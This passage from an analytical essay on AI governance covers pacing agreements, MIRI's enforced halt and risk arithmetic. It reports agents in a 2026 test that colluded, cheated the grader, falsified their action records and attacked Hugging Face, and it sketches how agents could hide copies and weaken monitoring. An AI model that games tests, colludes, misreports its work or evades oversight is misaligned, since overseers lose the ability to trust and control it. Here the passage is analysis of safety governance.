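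The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. Under some conditions both players pause, under others both race, and sometimes both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In the case the modellers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The article argues that Amodei expects Subversion and that chip controls are the wrong remedy, because in the model Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply is cut.

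A simplified calculation shows why that might be so. Suppose the laggard catches up with probability *q* if it sprints. Having caught up, it loses control of its AI with probability *p*, at a cost of *C*, and otherwise gains *W* from winning. Compared with staying behind, the sprint is worth

*q* × [(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *C*]

Chip controls make *q* smaller, but they cannot change whether the part in brackets is positive. If the laggard believes *p* is 10%, it will sprint unless it thinks losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If it believes *p* is 30%, a ratio of about 2.3 is enough to stop it. The calculation leaves out the price of a sprint, and a low enough *q* could make the sprint a waste of money. So chip controls do some good, but convincing Chinese leaders that they could lose control of their own AI might do more. According to the newspaper, Amodei's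 September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

### Measuring a speed limit

Amodei's international step has four levels, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest is a full pause. He modeled the third, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, on the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

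Those agreements capped missile launchers, which satellites can count. Satellites can't measure a rate of self-improvement, and a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one that is answering users' questions. States tend to ban what they can detect. The newspaper compares the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

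Embedded evaluators might be able to see it, but even companies that volunteered to host them have limited their access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but reports that neither has fully delivered employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. The Chinese government is unlikely to show its training methods to Americans if Anthropic hesitates to show its own to evaluators it chose.

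Embedded evaluators also need somebody to report to. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. He also observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

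Amodei's November essay partly meets this criticism by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit the speed of AI development so that full recursive self-improvement cannot happen, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. American law could then bind every company in the United States, including those that never volunteered, but it would not bind a laboratory in Shanghai.

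In the same essay Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and Mowshowitz asks how the company would find out. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show whether he and MIRI disagree about what is politically possible or about how dangerous AI is.

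### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November are evidence that companies can slow down despite competition. But each company chose when to stop and resume, and neither could make anyone else slow down. Six weeks is a fifth to a third of a lead of four to seven months. It is also about three times the gap between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, so a competitor that kept working could have caught up and overtaken the company that paused.

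Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to set up controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

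The accord does not slow any company down. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though the signatories may later see parts of it become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The accord is roughly a weaker version of Amodei's first step. It goes a little way towards his second, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, but it sets no limit on the rate of progress and does not address his third step.

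The United States and China made a little more progress on AI cooperation than most people expected. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. When Amodei returned to the subject in September, he applauded the hotline and the effort to encourage further cooperation, but he had no agreed limit on AI development to report. A hotline lets one government warn the other about an incident but does not prevent the incident.

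The Cold War gives some reason for hope about small steps like this one. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than two months later. But fear after the Cuban missile crisis motivated both agreements, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for another two decades. Still, the AI hotline could influence Chinese officials in a way that chip controls can't, because they may revise their own estimates of *p* and *C* if they learn in detail how an American company lost control of its agents.

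### MIRI's enforced halt

MIRI wants states to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Yudkowsky called for this in Time magazine in March 2023, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Eighteen months earlier he had dismissed the idea, saying that governments would have to risk nuclear war to enforce it. He doesn't seem to have found an easier way to enforce it since then, but he had lost hope in the alternatives.

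In 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team described four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- With a light touch, governments regulate little and companies continue much as they do now.
- In a national project, the United States races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control what others build.
- Under a threat of sabotage, rival states keep one another's AI projects in check by being ready to attack them.
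- With an off switch, states build the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and use them for a halt when they decide to.

Barnett and Scher think that every scenario except the off switch carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The White House accord fits their light-touch scenario. Amodei's entente is close to their national project scenario, and could easily turn into their sabotage scenario if China refuses to accept losing. The off switch is interesting because states can build it before they agree on when to use it, and because a serious limit on the pace of AI development would need much the same equipment.

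Later that year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft agreement that shows what the equipment might be. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which were standard for AI in 2023, and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. People could keep using existing AI systems.

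The two limits reinforce each other. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them would need about 6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or two years, to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A real run would take longer, because no training run keeps its chips fully busy. Breaking the training limit would therefore take years on a small unregistered cluster, or require hiding a big one.

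Inspectors would count chips, a task far more like counting missile launchers than measuring a rate of self-improvement would be. Because registered data centres may go on running existing models, inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody there is secretly training a new one.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after a little over four years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce a model like GPT-4, and after ten years it could match a run about 1,000 times larger today. The agreement therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. This ban is much harder to police, because satellite images and electricity records don't reveal a few people working on paper.

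Scher and colleagues thought that their terms would be technically sufficient if states adopted them at once, but warned that further progress could change this. AI has advanced a lot since then. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep it whatever a treaty requires, so a halt would now start from a worse position. They also admitted that the political will did not exist.

### How a halt would replace a pivotal act

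In MIRI's 2017 chain of reasoning, somebody aligns an AGI, uses it to get a technology, and uses that technology to end the acute risk period. A halt enforced by states would require none of these steps. Inspectors, chip registers and the threat of sanctions or force would stop the next developer, and states could start before anyone has solved any part of alignment. A halt would also avoid leaving a company with a machine that could coerce governments.

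Yudkowsky imagined an act so powerful that nobody could resist it. A treaty is weaker because it needs the continuing consent of the strongest countries, which are also the ones best able to break it. Countries that stay out raise the same problem as Critch's pivotal process, because the members have to coerce them or tolerate them. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his article that coercion could mean an airstrike, and that prospect helps to explain why governments have not rushed to sign up.

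While a halt works, nobody can build a catastrophic AGI. This could be called the end of the acute risk period or a suspension of it. The difference matters in practice when considering how long the halt must last. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that the halt collapses or somebody evades it. The table gives the chance that it survives for a given time.

| Chance of failure per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
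|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | under 1% |

If researchers need five years to solve alignment, even an unreliable treaty is probably good enough. If they need fifty, even a treaty with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 40% chance of failing before they finish. That yearly chance would probably rise as chips get cheaper and illicit research accumulates. Yudkowsky wants to wait for enhanced human intelligence, so he needs one of the difficult treaties on the right-hand side of the table.

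A halt could also end badly. If countries keep making chips for permitted uses during the halt, they will have far more chips when it ends than when it began. If the halt collapses, several governments could immediately start training runs much larger than any before, each fearing that the others had already started. If a pacing agreement lapses, by contrast, companies return to their old speed, which is also dangerous but involves no sudden jump.

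### What the time is for

Critics can object that these measures only postpone the problem. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two and MIRI perhaps decades, but afterwards somebody could still build dangerous AI. Advocates of a pivotal act can claim that it at least aims to end the acute risk period.

The pivotal act that Arbital describes in most detail also buys time, since its fifty uploaded researchers still have to solve alignment afterwards. Every other way out of the acute risk period needs time too. Developers need it to align their systems, software maintainers need months to make repairs, and countries need years to build defences against biological attack. In MIRI's own chain, the stable period is valuable because it gives people time to think. So the objection that governance only buys time is weak, provided that people use the time for something that will still protect them when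 the arrangement ends.

A stronger objection is that people will die during a delay whom AI could have saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as an extreme case, that powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the eight billion people alive, so the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A twenty-year halt would have to lower it by 15 points. MIRI's leaders, who put the chance above 90%, can easily believe that a halt would do this. Someone who puts it at 5% can't, since there are only 5 points to remove, but could still support Amodei's year or two. Delay looks better if we count future generations or if AI would prevent fewer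 deaths, but beliefs about the size of the danger still explain much of the disagreement between Amodei and MIRI.

Somebody also has to decide when MIRI's halt can end. The draft agreement would hold until AI development can continue without catastrophic risk, but it gives inspectors no test for whether that point has been reached. Governments under pressure to restart would argue that it had, and MIRI would probably disagree. OpenAI's plans also lack a stated test for when the danger is over, which is their most noticeable gap.

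## Whether the danger can fade without a decisive step

MIRI is looking for a point after which nobody can destroy the world with AGI. Many of its opponents instead expect the world to become a little safer each year until the remaining danger is too small to worry about. If that happened, people would hardly need a test for exactly when the danger ended. Whether it can happen is the main factual disagreement between the two sides, and part of that question is arithmetic.

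### How fast the yearly risk has to fall

Let *h*<sub>t</sub> be the chance of a catastrophe in year *t* if there hasn't been one already. The chance of getting through *n* years is then

(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *h*<sub>n</sub>)

Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe, *h*, stays at 1%. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so a catastrophe is more likely than not within that time, and it becomes almost certain over a long enough period.

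Now suppose *h* is 5% in the first year but falls steadily, halving every five years. For the first 38 years, the chance of having survived is lower in this world than in the one where *h* stays at 1%. By then nearly all of the danger has passed, so the chance of surviving for ever, measured from the start, is about 68%.

Eubanks's *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that something can last indefinitely only if its yearly chance of survival rises towards 100% fast enough. He measures the total danger in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level of risk that would be as dangerous as the whole future. The table applies this measure to a risk that starts at 5%.

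| Time for the yearly risk to halve | Years at risk | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.4 | 84% |
| 5 years | 7.7 | 68% |
| 10 years | 15 | 47% |
| 20 years | 29 | 23% |

A gradual strategy can therefore work without a dramatic event, but only if the yearly risk falls quickly and keeps falling. A successful pivotal act is the extreme case, in which the risk drops to zero at once. Whether attempting one is safer than a gradual strategy depends on how dangerous the act is and how quickly the yearly risk would otherwise fall. If the act has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, it is safer than every case in the table. If it has a one in three chance, it is slightly worse than a risk that halves every five years and much better than one that halves every ten.

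A small risk that never goes away can make a gradual strategy fail. Eubanks points out that any constant chance of something destroying everybody at once reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero, whatever other precautions people take. If a constant 0.1% annual risk is added to the risk that halves every five years, the chance of surviving a century is 61%, and of surviving a thousand years, 25%.

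Some strategies that fail this test are still acceptable, though. If the risk is 5% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, but the chance of having survived so far stays above 50% for more than half a million years.

The number of actors matters just as much. If each developer has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly risk is about 1% with ten developers and about 9.5% with a hundred. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives a formula for *E* independent actors who each have a yearly chance *P* of ending civilisation. The chance that civilisation lasts *y* years is (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>, which falls to 50% after roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. That is about 70 years with ten developers and seven with a hundred.

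Sotos, writing about engineered diseases, counted about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If all of them could end civilisation, each one's yearly chance of doing so would have to be below one in 26 million for civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a century. He adds that machine intelligences could count as actors too, and that good defences lower *E*, the number of actors able to do fatal damage. Without better defences, if the number of capable developers doubles while each one's risk halves, the total risk stays the same.

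None of these percentages is a measurement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and subject experts put it at 6%. These average roughly 0.01% and 0.08% a year. If these forecasts are right, the risk is much lower than the examples suggest, but MIRI's leaders think the forecasts are far too low.

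A yearly figure may also be the wrong way to describe the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats much of it as a "step" risk, which people face once, during the transition to superintelligence. Its author put the initial step risk at 50%, expected it to fall as alignment research accumulates, and suggested counting alignment as solved once the risk is about one in a thousand. That would take nine halvings, or 45 years if the risk halved every five years. Waiting helps only if nobody makes the transition early, and a low risk in each year before the transition doesn't show that the transition will be safe.

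### Whether capability will jump

If one system can outrun all the defences within weeks, *h* could be low for years and then suddenly very high. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Bensinger gave MIRI's reasons for expecting this. The first is that AGI is an invention, and an invention starts working at a particular time. The second is that general intelligence is useful almost everywhere. People have no special brain machinery for chemistry or physics, yet they can do both, so he expects a machine that does excellent physics to be at least passable at biology. He argued that if both claims are true, people will have to act fast or die, so a pivotal act is needed.

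Bensinger's opponent suspected that a single taste for sudden change lay behind MIRI staff's expectations of jumps in how AI systems work, jumps in what they can do, and a sudden rescue. Bensinger is right that a sudden danger calls for a fast response, so believing in both needs no special explanation. But the claim that the danger will be sudden is still a forecast. In 2022 he supported it partly by saying that GPT-3 wasn't a baby AGI. The most capable systems of 2026 descend from models like GPT-3 through many intermediate versions, which counts somewhat against him, although he could reply that the real invention is still to come.

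Christiano defended the gradual view in a debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes this as the view that investment in AI and AI systems' abilities increase continuously. Each round of defences would then face only a slightly stronger attacker.

Much of the 2026 evidence concerns how much AI already speeds up AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding tool, and that code output per person has grown eightfold. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might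 increase the risk of people losing control.

If coding takes up a third of a research project and everything else takes as long as before, writing code eight times faster makes the whole project only 1.4 times faster. Any extra code may also not advance the research.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied a more direct case, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The average gain per improvement was only about 4%, so a very large advance in this contest came from many small ones. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to try to improve on a record from March 2026. They made only small contributions,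 but people had already found the easy improvements by then, and newer models might do better.

Nobody can yet tell from such results whether AI progress will keep speeding up further progress. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two researchers describe a paper they wrote with seven other economists on how AI might accelerate its own development. They list several reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and the possibility that AI improves at research but not at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

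A small difference in that relationship can have a large effect. Suppose capability, on some scale, takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The first five doublings take 40 months and the next five take 13. If new ideas instead get harder to find and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the first five take 73 months and the next five take 118. Yet after two doublings the two cases are less than four months apart, a gap too small to detect reliably with today's measurements. In the accelerating case, the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks, so defenders who need two months to fix half of the known flaws would fall further behind with each new system.

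Tests can also show a jump where the underlying progress was smooth, and the sudden fall of AISI's hardened network may be an example. An attack with many steps works only if nearly all of them do, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. It then makes little difference to the defender that the progress was gradual. If an attack requires 30 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 4% of the time, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 74% of the time.

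Gradual progress also doesn't rule out one developer getting far enough ahead of its rivals to need restraining. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that even in a gradual takeoff, a technological lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably give one group a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world if it tried. The lower figure is under four months, so the leads researchers measured in 2026 may already be inside this range. But the estimate assumes that AI is by then transforming the economy, which makes each month of lead worth far more than it is today.

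Better data could settle part of this question fairly soon. METR has published a list of facts it would like the laboratories to release about how much AI helps their research. If each generation of models arrived sooner than the last while spending on computing and staff stayed level, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. But a steady trend up to today's level can't rule out a threshold just above it, which is what Bensinger's argument is about.

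### Whether aligned systems can restrain one that is not

Karnofsky and Christiano both hope that a dangerous system will appear in a world full of safe systems of similar strength. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds another reason for hope, which is that a misaligned model may act early. If it expects its makers to replace it within months, it can't wait until it is sure of winning. It may also overestimate its chances, or have a limited goal that doesn't require a takeover. The first rogue systems could then be weaker than humanity, or only about as strong, which would give people a chance to beat them and learn from the experience.

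MIRI expects a clever system to behave well until it can take over, but a model that is about to be replaced has less reason to wait. This argument would fail if the model thought its successors would share its goals, because it could then leave the takeover to them.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders have limited resources, and people may not trust even a well-behaved AGI enough to let it do what defence requires. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The measures he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anybody from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct.

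The law would also restrict the defenders. One reader of *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* pointed out that an AI that does what its owners intend has to stay within the law, since its owners are liable for it. Suppose a rogue system is running on hijacked computers in a dozen countries. It can keep breaking into more, but a company's defensive AI can't lawfully break into any of them to stop it. Governments could authorise such counterattacks in advance, but that would require the kind of agreement between countries that makes the political routes difficult.

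The hope for mutual restraint also depends on the defenders failing independently. Suppose five systems guard the same target, and each has a 10% chance of missing an attack. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five miss only one attack in 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance that an attack exploits a weakness they all share, the chance of failure rises to just over 2%, and adding a hundred more systems of the same kind can't bring it below 2%. At one attack a year, the chance of getting through a century without a failure is about 13%. Eubanks warns about this constant risk to everybody.

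OpenAI's agents had a chance to restrain one another during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on a shared message board at the time quickly joined in (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). At least one refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single model.

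That is a bad sign for any plan in which copies of one model watch each other. It is weaker evidence about defence in general, because nobody had told these agents to guard anything. They were also unrepresentative of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, because the ones that found the message board had mostly been looking for ways to cheat.

Researchers could test mutual restraint much more directly. AISI's hardened network had no defenders watching it. The institute could repeat the test with AI defenders from a different company, first as strong as the attacker and then a generation behind, and count how often they stopped the attack. Researchers would learn a good deal about systems of roughly equal strength but very little about a superintelligence, because none exists to use as the attacker.

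### Whether developers can trust the defenders

An AI that guards a power grid needs deep access to it. If the developer wrongly believes the AI is aligned, a misaligned system will be given access it would otherwise have had to steal. The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case so far of a developer misjudging its own systems.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to break a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to do that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden codes without doing the tasks. They then concluded from a published paper about the test that an automatic grader would read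 the records of their actions and disqualify them. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how that grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the codes.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside the task, but joined anyway because it would help the group. Some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications.

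Some of the circumstances were unusual. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off for the test. In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents falsified records to fool the grader, not people, and they described their plans openly in reasoning the reviewers could read.

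The reviewers themselves then had to decide how far to trust an AI. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out. They could not have done the review in six days without the model. Defenders may well face the same decision during a fast-moving attack, with less time to check the results.

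Ajeya Cotra, one of the reviewers, was alarmed by what they found. In her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. The figure describes how far behaviour had changed, not the probability of a takeover. She thinks that within six months leading agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. From there they might recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually take control of the company's research. She fears that the incident was the last clear warning, because later agents could hide better.

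Some readers were less convinced, and one thought the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their task, communicating and hiding things because it helped. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the agents any more trustworthy as guards, because a guard that breaks rules whenever they get in the way of its task is dangerous whether or not it has a larger goal.

Developers can still get a lot of defensive work out of systems they don't trust, but it is mostly slow work that people can check. When a model reports a flaw in a browser, engineers can reproduce the flaw, write or check the repair and test it before anyone installs it. Project Glasswing's defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview in this way without knowing anything about its goals. But they can't check a system this way if it has to respond to attacks within seconds, or if it decides which of a thousand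 alarms a person will see.

The review of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. A fuller investigation would answer some of these questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine the causes of the behaviour and check whether the remedies address them, work that could take weeks or months. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms of access and wanted a law forcing companies to admit independent investigators after serious incidents, similar to how the United States investigates aviation accidents.

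Even a complete investigation would only cover systems that could not have won. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody has a method that demonstrably controls even today's advanced general-purpose systems. An incident can show that a developer was wrong to trust a model, but if MIRI is right that a scheming model waits for its chance, no number of passed tests can show that a much stronger model deserves trust. To settle this before such a model exists, researchers would need to read a system's aims from its internal workings, which is roughly what MIRI asked for in 2017.
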